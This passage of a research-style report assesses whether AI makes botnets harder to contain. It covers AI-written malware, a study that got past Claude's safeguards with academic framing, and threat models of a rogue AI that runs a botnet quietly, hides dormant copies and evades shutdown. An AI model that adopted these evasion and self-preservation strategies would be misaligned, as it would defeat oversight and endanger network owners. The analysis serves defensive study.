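In every case people used the AI for their own ends, and none of these programs is known to have built a botnet.

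PROMPTFLUX comes closest to malware that keeps rewriting itself. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. But in at least one version, the malware's author had disabled the step that would install the new code. Each rewritten copy also had to keep the key for Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite. A signature could match those fixed parts unless the author found a way to vary them too. Google also disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

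PROMPTSTEAL was better disguised. It fetched its commands from an open-weight model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the file contained no commands for a signature to match. It also posed as an image-generating program, which would have a plausible reason to contact Hugging Face.

The filler in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM was clumsier. Comments in CANFAIL's code mark which blocks do nothing, and LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Google's analysts think the filler was meant to hide the harmful code, but its presence in real attacks doesn't show that it helped the malware avoid detection.

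MalwareTech points out that PromptLock was a New York University research project and that nobody had used it in a real attack. News sites and security companies had discussed it for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware.

In February 2026, Google's analysts had not seen any state-backed group gain a breakthrough capability from AI. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used autonomous multi-agent systems. This is a larger change in how attackers work, but it does not by itself make their malware harder to recognise.

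### TuxBot, a botnet largely written by AI

TuxBot v3 is a set of programs for building and renting out a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices. Unit 42 obtained its source code and found that a language model had written a significant part of it. The files still contained the model's notes to itself, and about 60 of them carried its warning that the code was only for education and authorised security research.

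Roughly 70 percent of TuxBot works. It can guess passwords from a list of 1,496 default logins (Mirai began with 62), receive encrypted commands and flood targets with traffic. Most of its exploits fail. Sixteen look complete, but no other part of the program starts them. Another set fails because the tool that packages the exploits and the program that reads them expect different formats. Unit 42 thinks a manual review would have caught such mistakes immediately.

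TuxBot's polymorphic engine is also dead code, meaning it is in the program but never runs. Other forms of concealment do work. The bot uses the names of ordinary system programs, moves between 21 folders and checks for analysis tools. But it identifies itself as "TuxBot" in its web requests, which would make the traffic easy to recognise however often someone rewrote the code.

A test version of the bot appeared in January 2026 on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Unit 42 saw a live control server in March and six new versions of the bot in April, so somebody was probably using it, but there is no estimate of how many devices it infected. The operator may also have a better version, since the live server's greeting differs from the one in the source code and Unit 42 fixed several faults with a few prompts to a language model.

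TuxBot is good evidence that AI can help one person assemble a large botnet program, but it provides little evidence that AI makes a botnet hard to detect, because the part meant to evade detection was never connected.

### How much AI-written copies differ

To test AI-written disguise directly, Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program 200 times. They got around the model's safeguards by presenting the work as academic research. The program had to find certain files, encrypt them and send them to a server, with a fourth piece of code joining these steps. In half of the runs, the prompt described only the task. In the other half, it also described earlier versions and told the model to do something different. The researchers counted only programs that worked in automatic tests.

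The model varied its code even without the instruction to do so. When it was given that instruction, every copy had its own encryption method. For three of the four pieces of code, a standard technique for grouping similar programs failed to group 88 to 93 percent of the varied copies. This could slow down analysts who sort thousands of new files a day into known families.

Yet a single signature caught every copy. The researchers' prompts had fixed the names of the program's pieces and the way they called one another, and the signature matched those names. An attacker could vary the names or, as Hortea and colleagues acknowledge, remove this weakness by asking for the program in one piece. The perfect detection rate therefore depends heavily on the design of the experiment. The researchers also excluded signatures made up only of common programming words, to avoid false alarms, but that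 does not measure how many harmless programs the signature would flag.

Their conclusion that open-weight models cannot yet produce such variants reliably is even weaker, because they tested only seven very small models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and the models produced working code in 5.1 percent of attempts. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that wrote Lee's Firefox exploits, is far larger and would very probably do better.

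Each working program cost $0.41 without the instruction to vary and $0.73 with it. At the higher price, giving each of 100,000 bots its own version would cost $73,000, while encrypting each copy with a new key costs almost nothing. One new version a day for the whole botnet would cost less than $270 a year. AI rewriting therefore suits an operator who wants frequent new versions better than one who wants every copy to be unique.

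The copies' network behaviour varied much less than their code. Without the instruction, all 100 copies used the same basic method to send data and gave up after ten seconds. With it, they used nine combinations of methods, but two of these accounted for 86 percent of the copies. A defender watching the network would have needed a few rules instead of one.

### What rewriting cannot easily hide

However often an operator rewrites a bot, it still has to run on the machine, receive commands and do something useful for him. Many bots also have to help infect other machines. MalwareTech similarly argues that intruders who use unknown flaws still arrive on a machine that belongs to the defender, where their actions can give them away.

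Recruitment is often the most visible part of a botnet's activity. An AI that reviewed Mirai's code might have removed the shortcut that made its probes easy to identify, but the bots would still have probed addresses where no device existed.

An operator can make a bot's contact with its control server harder to spot by using a service that many harmless programs also use, as Kimwolf did with Ethereum. Malware that queries a company's AI model creates another contact, which the company can see. Iranian state hackers gave Gemini a script containing an encryption key and the name of their control server, which helped Google disrupt their campaign, according to Google's analysts.

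How easily a botnet is noticed also depends on what it does. A flood of traffic gives the victim good reason to investigate. Relaying other people's traffic is harder to notice because it can resemble the owner's own browsing. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on an application that Google's analysts think manages such a relay network. The application supports several types of device, including routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices. In this case AI helped to hide where traffic came from, which may be more useful to an operator than new code. Acting slowly also attracts less notice, though it limits what the botnet can do.

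Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to vary their behaviour as well. They argue that conventional botnets and worms act the same way on every machine, so one shared signature can stop them all, whereas an agent could act differently on each. The laboratory worm did vary its attacks, but defenders could still have looked for common patterns in its noisy scanning and its queries to a language model. An AI acting for itself would also have trouble hiding, because it has to run its model on some machine, and heavy use of a graphics processor is harder to disguise than a file.

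### False alarms

Detectors that analyse a program's behaviour are harder to fool by rewriting its code, but they sometimes flag harmless programs. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes detection rules based on what programs do when they run. The rules wrongly flagged at most 3.5 percent of harmless programs in any month, compared with 8.8 percent when the model classified the programs directly. The rules' performance also declined less over time than that of the other behaviour-based methods tested.

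Even a false-positive rate of 3.5 percent is high for a detector that works without human review. On a home computer with 200 harmless programs, it would mean about seven false alarms. A laboratory that sorts suspicious files can check those by hand, but an antivirus program that deleted seven harmless programs would soon lose its users.

Detectors that avoid false alarms can still miss malware. *MalTool* (2026) tested detectors on malicious and harmless add-on tools for AI agents. VirusTotal flagged none of the harmless tools, while several other detectors flagged many of them. Most detectors missed nearly all the tools that hijacked computing resources or carried out denial-of-service attacks. These tools are not bots, but bots do both of those things, and the code for them can look ordinary. For example, a denial-of-service attack can consist of normal web requests sent by 100,000 machines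 at the same moment.

Hortea and colleagues did not test detection by behaviour. All their programs find files, encrypt them and send them away, so a rule that detects this sequence should catch all 200. It would also flag some backup programs, which legitimately do the same things. A useful rule has to catch rewritten malware without flagging such programs.

### AI as a malware analyst

Language models can also help defenders understand malware they have captured. Unit 42 repaired parts of TuxBot with a model's help and learned how a finished version would behave before encountering one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort and interpret security alerts, and say research shows that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances of success.

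MalwareTech doubts that sorting alerts faster would help much, because companies often lose more time between confirming an alert and acting on it. According to the security company CrowdStrike, intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to go from a first foothold to another machine or higher privileges. If a company takes 30 minutes to disconnect the first machine, sorting the alert instantly won't stop an intruder who moves at that speed. MalwareTech suggests disconnecting the machine automatically for types of alert that are rarely false, which existing software can do without generative AI.

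This objection is convincing for ransomware, which can ruin a company within an hour, but less so for botnets. A botnet operator usually needs each bot for weeks, so an AI that found an infection after a day would still remove most of the bot's value.

Attackers can also try to deceive the AI analyst. FRUITSHELL, which Google's analysts have seen in real operations, contains text written to mislead security systems that use language models. Another method is to test malware before releasing it. One user uploaded many slightly different copies of HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, possibly to see which ones antivirus programs caught. Hortea and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to the defender's model could keep rewriting a program until the model no longer recognised it. Such testing works best against detectors the attacker can obtain or query, and is difficult against an internet provider's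 private monitoring of its own network.

### Devices that run no detector

Home routers, cameras and TV boxes usually run no malware detector. Many have little spare memory, and their owners can't easily install an antivirus program. Google's built-in scanner protects Android devices that come with its Play services, but many cheap TV boxes lack those services. Because most of these devices have no detector to evade, TuxBot's broken disguise probably made little difference to its operator.

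Rival botnets are an exception. TuxBot searches a device's memory for signatures of Mirai and four other kinds of malware, and shuts down any it finds. On some routers, a rival botnet may be the only program looking for malware. Polymorphic code could help a bot survive such a search, but this would mostly affect which botnet controls the device rather than whether it is infected.

Changing the code can also delay analysts who use decoy devices to collect malware. If every copy has different code, analysts may not immediately see that two copies belong to the same botnet. They can still run both copies in isolation and compare the servers each one contacts.

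Defenders have therefore had to contain botnets of home devices mainly by watching networks, the method least threatened by using AI to disguise malicious code. Such disguise could matter more on well-maintained computers, where detectors help owners find and remove infections. In the simple model's slow-exploit case, if better disguise doubled the average cleaning time to 60 days, R would rise from 0.59 to about 1.18, and the botnet would persist even if exploits arrived no faster. No test has yet shown that disguising code with AI delays cleaning that much.

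## Patience and the computing power an AI operator needs

An operator can also avoid detection by doing very little with its botnet. Criminals rarely do this because they need income soon. Someone who rents out a botnet has customers who want an attack this week, so the bots flood websites and look for new victims, and defenders notice. An AI acting for itself might have no customers, so it could take over some machines and leave them almost idle for months or years until it had a use for them. If defenders find botnets mainly by noticing attacks and attempts to spread, its botnet might never enter the containment cycle.

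Human operators can be patient too. Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015) point out in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* that the malware Regin ran from at least 2008 until its discovery in 2014, and Sality lasted far longer. The argument therefore depends on an AI operator having more reason to wait than a criminal would.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when waiting pays. Their attacker has some means of breaking into a target, such as an exploit, and knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake later. Using the exploit may reveal it, but if the attacker holds it back, somebody may patch the flaw first. Waiting makes sense if use is likely to reveal the exploit, if an unused exploit is likely to keep working, and if a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. When the stakes are constant, as they are for criminals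 who sell stolen card details, the best policy is to use the exploit as soon and as long as possible. (Some of these quantities are hard to measure, and Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, offer a model with fewer of them.)

So the operator's goals matter more than whether the operator is an AI. A criminal's AI would have to earn money every month, as the criminal does now. The argument from patience applies to an AI, or a government, that is waiting for a rare occasion.

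### How much use an operator gets from a machine

A botnet operator also has to decide how heavily to use each machine. Let u be the level of use, from 0 (idle) to 1 (constant full use), and let h(u) be the daily chance that someone finds and removes the infection. The machine then stays infected for 1/h(u) days on average, and the operator gets u/h(u) machine-days of use from it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that h(u) = 0.001 + 0.1u². The first term is the risk of discovery from causes unrelated to use, such as a routine check. The second is the risk from use, which quadruples when the operator works the machine twice as hard.

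| Level of use | Average time until discovery | Total use before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 days | 10 machine-days |
| 50% | 38 days | 19 machine-days |
| 10% | 500 days | 50 machine-days |
| 1% | 990 days | 10 machine-days |

With these numbers, 10 percent is the best level. It gives the operator five times as much use of the machine as running it at full capacity, but at a tenth of the pace, and it takes about 110 days on average to catch up. A level of 1 percent is too cautious, because the machine yields no more than it would at full capacity and the operator needs almost three years to get it. *Stealing Reality* (2010) describes the same trade-off for malware that collects information as it moves through a network, where slow copies may escape detection for a long time but gather little.

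The advantage of patience depends on the squared term. If the risk rose only in proportion to use, so that h(u) = 0.001 + 0.1u, 10 percent use would yield 9.1 machine-days and full use 9.9, so the operator would gain nothing by being patient.

Which curve is more accurate probably depends on how defenders find the infection. An owner may overlook a computer that is slightly slower than usual but not one whose fan runs all night, which fits the squared term. A network operator with a list of known control servers can recognise a bot the first time it contacts one, however little else it does. The pattern of activity also matters. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of adaptive malware and the detectors that look for it, found that malware with a relaxed deadline could become harder to detect without getting less done.

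### Growing quietly

An operator has to infect machines before he can leave them idle. Suppose u also sets how intensively each bot tries to infect other machines. In the simple model of infection and cleaning, a bot then infects up to 0.5u machines a day and people clean it at the rate h(u), so R is proportional to u/h(u). In the slow-exploit case, running the bots at 10 percent intensity instead of 100 percent raises R from 0.20 to 0.99, which is almost enough for the botnet to persist without better exploits.

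In the fast-exploit case, R rises from 1.7 to 8.3, but the botnet takes 47 days to double instead of 11. Growing from 100 bots to 100,000 would take more than 15 months, compared with three and a half months at full effort.

Eshghi and colleagues looked for the best compromise between spreading and hiding. Their attacker can plant two versions of the same malware, one that copies itself and is visible to defenders, and a hidden one that does not spread. The best strategy was always to plant only the spreading version at first, then switch at a certain point to planting only the hidden one. But in their model, defenders have no patches and cannot tell which machines are infected. Real defenders who captured a copy of the spreading version could study it and use what they learned to look for machines infected with the hidden one.

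Patience also hides a small botnet much better than a large one. In a botnet of 10,000 machines at 10 percent use, people would find about 20 infections a day, and they would still find 10 if every machine were idle. Suppose that one discovery in 1,000 leads an analyst to the rest of the botnet. At 10 percent use, the operator of 10,000 machines would be exposed after 50 days on average, and the operator of 100 machines after almost 14 years. If both replaced the machines they lost, they would get the same 50,000 machine-days of use before being exposed, but the smaller botnet would take a hundred times as long to deliver it.

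An AI that hid for years would therefore have to accept a small botnet or a very slow one, so it would be largely contained even if nobody found it.

### What waiting costs

Even without being discovered, operators lose machines when owners replace them or reinstall the software, and when rival botnets take them over. If 1 percent of machines are lost this way each day, however lightly the operator uses them, 10 percent use yields 8.3 machine-days, less than the 9.0 from full use. The best level of use rises to about a third, which yields 15 machine-days. Light use therefore works better on a forgotten camera that nobody will touch for years than on a computer whose owner looks after it.

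An exploit held in reserve can also stop working. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. Holding an exploit back was quite safe then, but it is probably less safe now that so many people search for flaws with AI, as the duplicates in the Glasswing ledger suggest.

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and using an exploit halves its chance of surviving to the next year. If an unused exploit is certain to survive, the attacker should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. If it has only a 10 percent chance of surviving, the attacker should use it even on a roll of 1. So when defenders find flaws faster, attackers have a reason to hurry, which makes them easier to notice.

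The operator's own AI model also becomes outdated. An AI that stayed idle for 500 days would face defenders whose models were more than a year newer. It could switch to a newer open-weight model, but it would have to download a large file, and the new model might not fit on the same hardware. An AI with goals of its own would also need to be confident that its replacement shared them.

Waiting could also give an AI more places to run. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking and machines with GPUs to become more common. This is a reason to delay building a botnet rather than to build one now and leave it idle.

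### Where the AI would run

An idle bot costs its operator almost nothing. But an AI operator has to run a model whenever it makes a decision, so it depends more on particular machines and companies than a criminal with an ordinary botnet does.

If an AI operator uses a company's model, the company can cut it off. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues on AI systems that could run long hacking campaigns without people, calls this a single point of failure. The report cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which Anthropic detected the attackers within roughly ten days and banned their accounts. An operator that made only a few requests a day might go unnoticed for longer, but would still depend on the company continuing to offer the model.

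To run elsewhere, a company's model would first need a copy of its own weights, the parameters that make up the model. The weights of most leading models are on the developer's servers, often behind strong security. Without a copy, the model would have to hand the work to an open-weight model, as the Claude and GPT models did in Air and colleagues' tests.

An open-weight model needs suitable hardware. Air and colleagues ran their largest model on two H100s, powerful data-centre GPUs that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Their smaller models needed a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 for a full year. An AI that rents its hardware therefore has to earn or steal the money for it, which weakens the argument that it has no need to do anything that attracts attention.

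A patient AI could lower those bills by running less often. At one hour a day, it would pay about $370 to $730 a year, which it might earn without attracting attention. It would also have to open a cloud account. Ee and colleagues report that even large cloud companies mostly check whether a customer can pay, but they also cite tests in which AI agents failed identity checks completely. A person who helped the AI pass such a check could be found and arrested.

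Stealing the hardware avoids the rent but makes discovery more likely. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. Those servers are also expensive, so their owners have more reason to monitor them than a household has to monitor its router. The weights of the largest model Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes, about 33,000 times the size of WannaCry's main program file. Uploading them over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take about 13 hours.

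Defenders could also look for unusual GPU use and newly installed software that runs language models, but both are normal in a company that works with AI. Air and colleagues found no fixed pattern in how their agents copied and set up the models, so a detection rule written for one copy could miss the next.

Infected cameras and routers could rely on a few machines with GPUs, as most copies of the laboratory worm did. The AI operator would then depend on those machines as much as a criminal depends on control servers, so defenders who found the GPU machines could stop the AI without cleaning every camera and router.

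### Running an AI on a botnet

An AI operator could try to get its computing power from the botnet itself. Ee and colleagues consider a botnet of gaming computers, which have fairly powerful GPUs. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, so it is clearly possible to take computing power from many owners at once. But Ee and colleagues expect mixed hardware and slow, inconsistent throughput to cause problems, and they found only limited theoretical work on using botnets for AI.

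Mining works well on a botnet because each machine can do its share alone. But a model too large for one computer has to be split across several, and each word or piece of a word (a token) has to pass through all of them before work on the next can begin. Suppose ten home computers share a model and each step between them takes 0.03 seconds. Not counting the time for calculations, one token takes 0.3 seconds and a 500-token answer takes two and a half minutes. The laboratory worm needed hundreds of answers for each target, and at this speed 300 answers would take more than 12 hours.

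A patient operator could tolerate that, and could have the computers work on many questions at once. Computers that go offline are a bigger problem. If each of the ten is switched on 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten are available only 11 percent of the time. The operator would need spare copies of every part of the model, which means infecting more machines and generating more traffic that somebody could notice.

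A smaller model does not need to be split. Air and colleagues note that, by Epoch AI's estimate, two of the Qwen models they tested are small enough to run on a high-end gaming GPU. The better of the two copied itself successfully in a third of its runs, which makes it usable but far from reliable. An operator with a thousand such computers would have many modestly capable hacking agents rather than one excellent one. That may be enough to attack neglected devices, but it is less likely to work against well-maintained ones.

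The formula u/h(u) also shows how many computers such an operator would have to replace. An AI that needs as much computing as 100 gaming GPUs running constantly would need 100 computers at full use and would lose about ten a day. At 10 percent use, it would need 1,000 computers but lose two a day. Patience therefore reduces the number of replacements it must recruit by four-fifths, provided that the AI can build the larger botnet and that owners do not often switch off or replace their machines.

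Ee and colleagues think stolen logins for cloud services, or GPU time bought on demand, would be easier sources of computing power than a botnet. A sudden rise in an account's use can alert the cloud company, but an AI with many stolen accounts could treat each one as expendable. For such an AI, a botnet of routers might be more useful for hiding where its traffic comes from than for running the model.

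### Whether anyone could shut it down

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, set out an early version of this threat in November 2024, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It described AI agents that acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR thought authorities could not practically shut down such agents once they ran on hidden GPU clusters, but its researchers disagreed about whether the agents would ever reach a dangerous scale.

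*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that once a population of self-copying agents is running in the wild, no single party has the authority to shut it all down. The same is true of ordinary botnets spread over many countries, yet defenders have contained them.

Ee and colleagues expect an AI of this kind to prioritise survival over staying hidden. It could keep dormant copies in several places and start them only if the active ones disappeared. A dormant copy takes up storage but uses no GPU, so it would be much harder to notice than a working one. The AI might even set up its own data centres with help from people. Ee and colleagues offer these strategies as illustrations and say it is unclear which would work.

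They consider permanent shutdown extraordinarily difficult once such an AI has machines all over the world. But they also describe a milder outcome, in which constant pressure from the authorities keeps the population stable and the agents become the "roaches of the internet". This would be containment in the sense used for botnets. They think it could fail if the AI learned to improve itself from experience with few resources, or if a government protected the buildings where it runs. They call the second possibility highly speculative, because the AI would need great diplomatic skill and most governments would not trust it.

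Defenders would have some advantages they lack against ordinary botnets. A large GPU cluster occupies a building and draws a lot of power, so police can find it and switch it off. If the AI uses an open-weight model, defenders can download the same model and look for inputs that confuse or stop it. Ee and colleagues also suggest decoys, such as fake marketplaces for computing power, and cite an experiment in which AI attackers spent about 90 percent of their commands on decoy machines. An AI short of GPUs has a strong reason to investigate an unprotected one, even if it is otherwise very patient.

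METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is relevant to how such an AI might get started. METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, with access to each company's most capable model. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months, so this finding is probably out of date. The finding also concerns agents inside AI companies, where the hardware and model weights are already available, and it does not revise what METR wrote about hidden clusters in 2024.

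Jamieson O'Reilly, who also commented on the laboratory worm, said he knew of nobody who had yet used a locally run language model to spread malware in the wild, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped it as a trigger in 2026, and that OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it. Yet replication success rates in AISI's tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, which is evidence against an AI building a botnet for its own ends. That finding is less reassuring about AI operators that people release on purpose, as Palisade's researchers did in their tests.

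## What attacks on live systems show so far

If AI were already weakening containment, control servers should be multiplying or surviving longer, botnets should be growing, and the effects of takedowns should be fading sooner than they used to. Several organisations publish figures on these points, but they count different things and leave a lot out.

### Control servers

Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of abusive internet addresses, counts the control servers it finds in each half-year. These figures come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) and the edition before it:

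| Period | All control servers | Aisuru | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 17,258 | not in the top 20 | 361 |
| July–December 2025 | 21,425 | 1,023 | 380 |
| January–June 2026 | 14,952 | 594 | 254 |

The total was 13,720 in the second half of 2024. It rose by more than half over the next year, then fell by 30 percent, losing most of that gain. Such a fall would be surprising if AI had made it much easier for operators to replace their servers.

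However, the total is weak evidence about botnets of home devices, because Aisuru and Mirai together had only about 7 percent of the servers that Spamhaus linked to the 20 most common kinds of malware in early 2026. Most of the others ran remote-access trojans, which let an intruder control a computer, or tools for penetration testing (authorised break-ins to look for weaknesses), which criminals also use. One of these testing tools, Cobalt Strike, accounts for more than a third of the fall in the total. Its servers dropped from 3,451 to 1,110, while those of a free alternative, Sliver, rose from 1,904 to 3,008, so some criminals may just have changed tools.

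While the number of servers fell, the number of control-server names under the 20 most abused domain endings, such as .com, rose from roughly 12,000 in late 2025 to 18,700 in early 2026. Operators may be using more names with fewer servers, which would help them survive the loss of any one name. In January, Arnold (2026) warned in *Botnet Spotlight* that defenders should not rely on blocking server addresses alone, and expected the servers to move to less careful hosting companies instead of declining for good. Some did move, since Stark Industries, a host that Spamhaus associates with Russian hackers, entered the ranking in second place with 931 new servers.

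Spamhaus's counts of new and active control servers at individual hosting companies allow a rough estimate of how long the servers last, which Spamhaus does not report. If the active count is typical of any given day, dividing it by the number of new servers per day gives the average lifetime. Between late 2025 and early 2026, this estimate fell from about 23 days to 14 at DigitalOcean and from 45 to 7 at Contabo, but rose from 14 to 22 at Amazon. Some hosting companies, though not all, therefore seem to be removing control servers faster.

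Takedowns have had equally mixed effects. Latrodectus, which installs other malware, was taken down in May 2025 but returned later that year with 370 servers, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2025. It dropped out of the top 20 again in early 2026. A November 2025 operation hit both Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords, and VenomRAT, a remote-access trojan. Police arrested only VenomRAT's alleged developer, yet Rhadamanthys fell out of the top 20 while VenomRAT stayed in it with 39 percent fewer servers. Whether a takedown lasts evidently depends on more than an arrest.

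### Infected machines

Device counts look worse for defenders. Many more devices took part in DDoS attacks after the March 2026 takedown than before it. Around the end of May, Dutch police also acted against a botnet of at least 17 million computers, phones, tablets and other devices. That is more than five times as many as the four botnets in the March operation had hijacked. According to SecurityWeek, the botnet's operators allegedly used it as a residential proxy network, which relays other people's traffic through home connections.

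Option One Tech's *The June 2026 Cybersecurity Briefing* (2026) reports that the botnet ran on more than 200 servers in the Netherlands. Two hundred servers would be little more than 1 percent of Spamhaus's total for the half-year, so the number of servers can fall while the number of infected machines rises. A count of devices taking part in DDoS attacks could also miss this botnet, because relaying traffic is not a DDoS attack. Neither account mentions AI.

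Other counts have different gaps. The Shadowserver Foundation's daily reports missed most of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues could see. Counting addresses can also understate the number of devices, because a whole household may share one address. Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, sees attacks on its own customers, so its totals can grow when it gains customers. None of these sources separates botnets that use AI from botnets that don't.

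Not all operators are getting faster. SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that a Mirai botnet had started exploiting a flaw in discontinued D-Link routers a year after the exploit code became public.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not report a rise in serious attacks. Its head, Richard Horne, told a conference in the spring that it was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly as many as the previous October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). On November 3, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Officials said then that the surge in newly found flaws had not yet led to a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

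Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It said attackers were using frameworks that let AI agents carry out much of a break-in. People had built these to test their own defences, but attackers could combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also said the frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run.

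The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This may explain how both of its November statements can be true, because an AI agent that finds a forgotten password or an unprotected service adds to the number of attacks but not to the number of exploited software flaws. In the simple model, such attacks mostly raise b, the rate at which an attacker gets into vulnerable machines, and may not change v, the rate at which protected machines become vulnerable.

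The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

On December 5 the FBI issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (A presidential order requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) It describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police, but the FBI did not say how many incidents there were. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

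Both the British and the American warnings single out a framework called ARTEX. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), ARTEX appeared in July and criminals were misusing it within weeks. GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after GitHub removed it. Many may belong to researchers or companies testing their own networks rather than to attackers. Such a tool is hard to withdraw because deleting a public program doesn't affect the copies people already have, whereas taking down a botnet's servers at least cuts off some bots.

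ThreatRoundup also notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

### The internet provider's servers

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) summarises Microsoft's more detailed account of one of these intrusions. An attacker got into a server at an unnamed internet provider and was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, the attacker had planted remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers. When a login, tool or network route failed, the attacker quickly tried another. Several parts of the intrusion ran at the same time.

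The attacker's server was running CyberStrikeAI, another AI framework, but Microsoft could not tell which steps the AI carried out and which a person did. The attack's speed does not show which it was, because the fastest intruder CrowdStrike has recorded moved on from a first foothold in only 27 seconds.

The attacker in this case used failures to choose the next step, as the laboratory worm did. The intrusion spread as an older worm would, through the same weakness in all three neighbouring servers. Fixing that weakness in time would have protected them.

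One of the provider's defences, a network rule, stopped the hijacked servers from connecting directly to an outside machine, but within minutes the attacker had built a relay through another server that the rule did not cover. A partial restriction may work well against an attacker who follows a script and gives up when the script fails, but much less well against one who looks for a way round.

Over the following weeks, the attacker replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX but kept the same infrastructure, even though their methods changed quickly during the break-in. Anyone who had already blocked that infrastructure would still have been protected.

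These attackers broke into organisations, often to steal data, and neither Microsoft, the NCSC nor the FBI describes them as building a botnet. The reports are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks now happen outside the laboratory, but they don't show whether the machines would stay hijacked through patching, takedown and cleaning.

### Hutchins's case against the alarm

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, argued in September 2026 that people greatly overestimate what AI adds to cyberattacks. The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in less than a day in 1988. A bare server put online today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, some from copies of WannaCry that are still spreading. Hutchins considers language models one of the slowest ways to automate anything, which fits the laboratory worm's pace.

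AI might add more to attacks inside company networks, where intruders still do much of the work by hand. Hutchins thinks criminals could have automated that work with ordinary scripts years ago but didn't bother because they were already succeeding. He also notes that intruders have been moving faster since 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Since companies already lose to human intruders, he would rather see them make their networks harder to move through than buy an AI that reacts faster. For example, a company can give every computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password does not open them all. It can also let testers start from a hijacked computer and see how far they get.

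His claim that few criminals use AI is now the most out of date, though it may well have been true when he made it. Rapid7 saw little use of AI in the incidents it tracked from July to September, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. He wrote that criminals ignored AI because they choose whatever is cheap, good enough and easy to maintain. That preference also explains why they took it up. At the time it led them to rent other criminals' services, and a few weeks later it also led them to download a free framework.

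His evidence about what models can do was already out of date. He relied on Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on AISI's undefended test network, but a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version also completed a simulated industrial control network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

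The latest results are far stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with the models' safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run. The network had better security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, plus one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

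Costs have changed even more. Hutchins estimated that Mythos Preview would cost $8,000 to $42,000 per successful break-in, enough to hire several human hackers instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder network was $168, about a fiftieth of his lower figure. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Criminals cannot simply buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but the NCSC expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027. In AISI's testing, a misconfiguration gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, and nobody was watching for intruders. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable on a real network, though somebody would still have to act in time to stop them.

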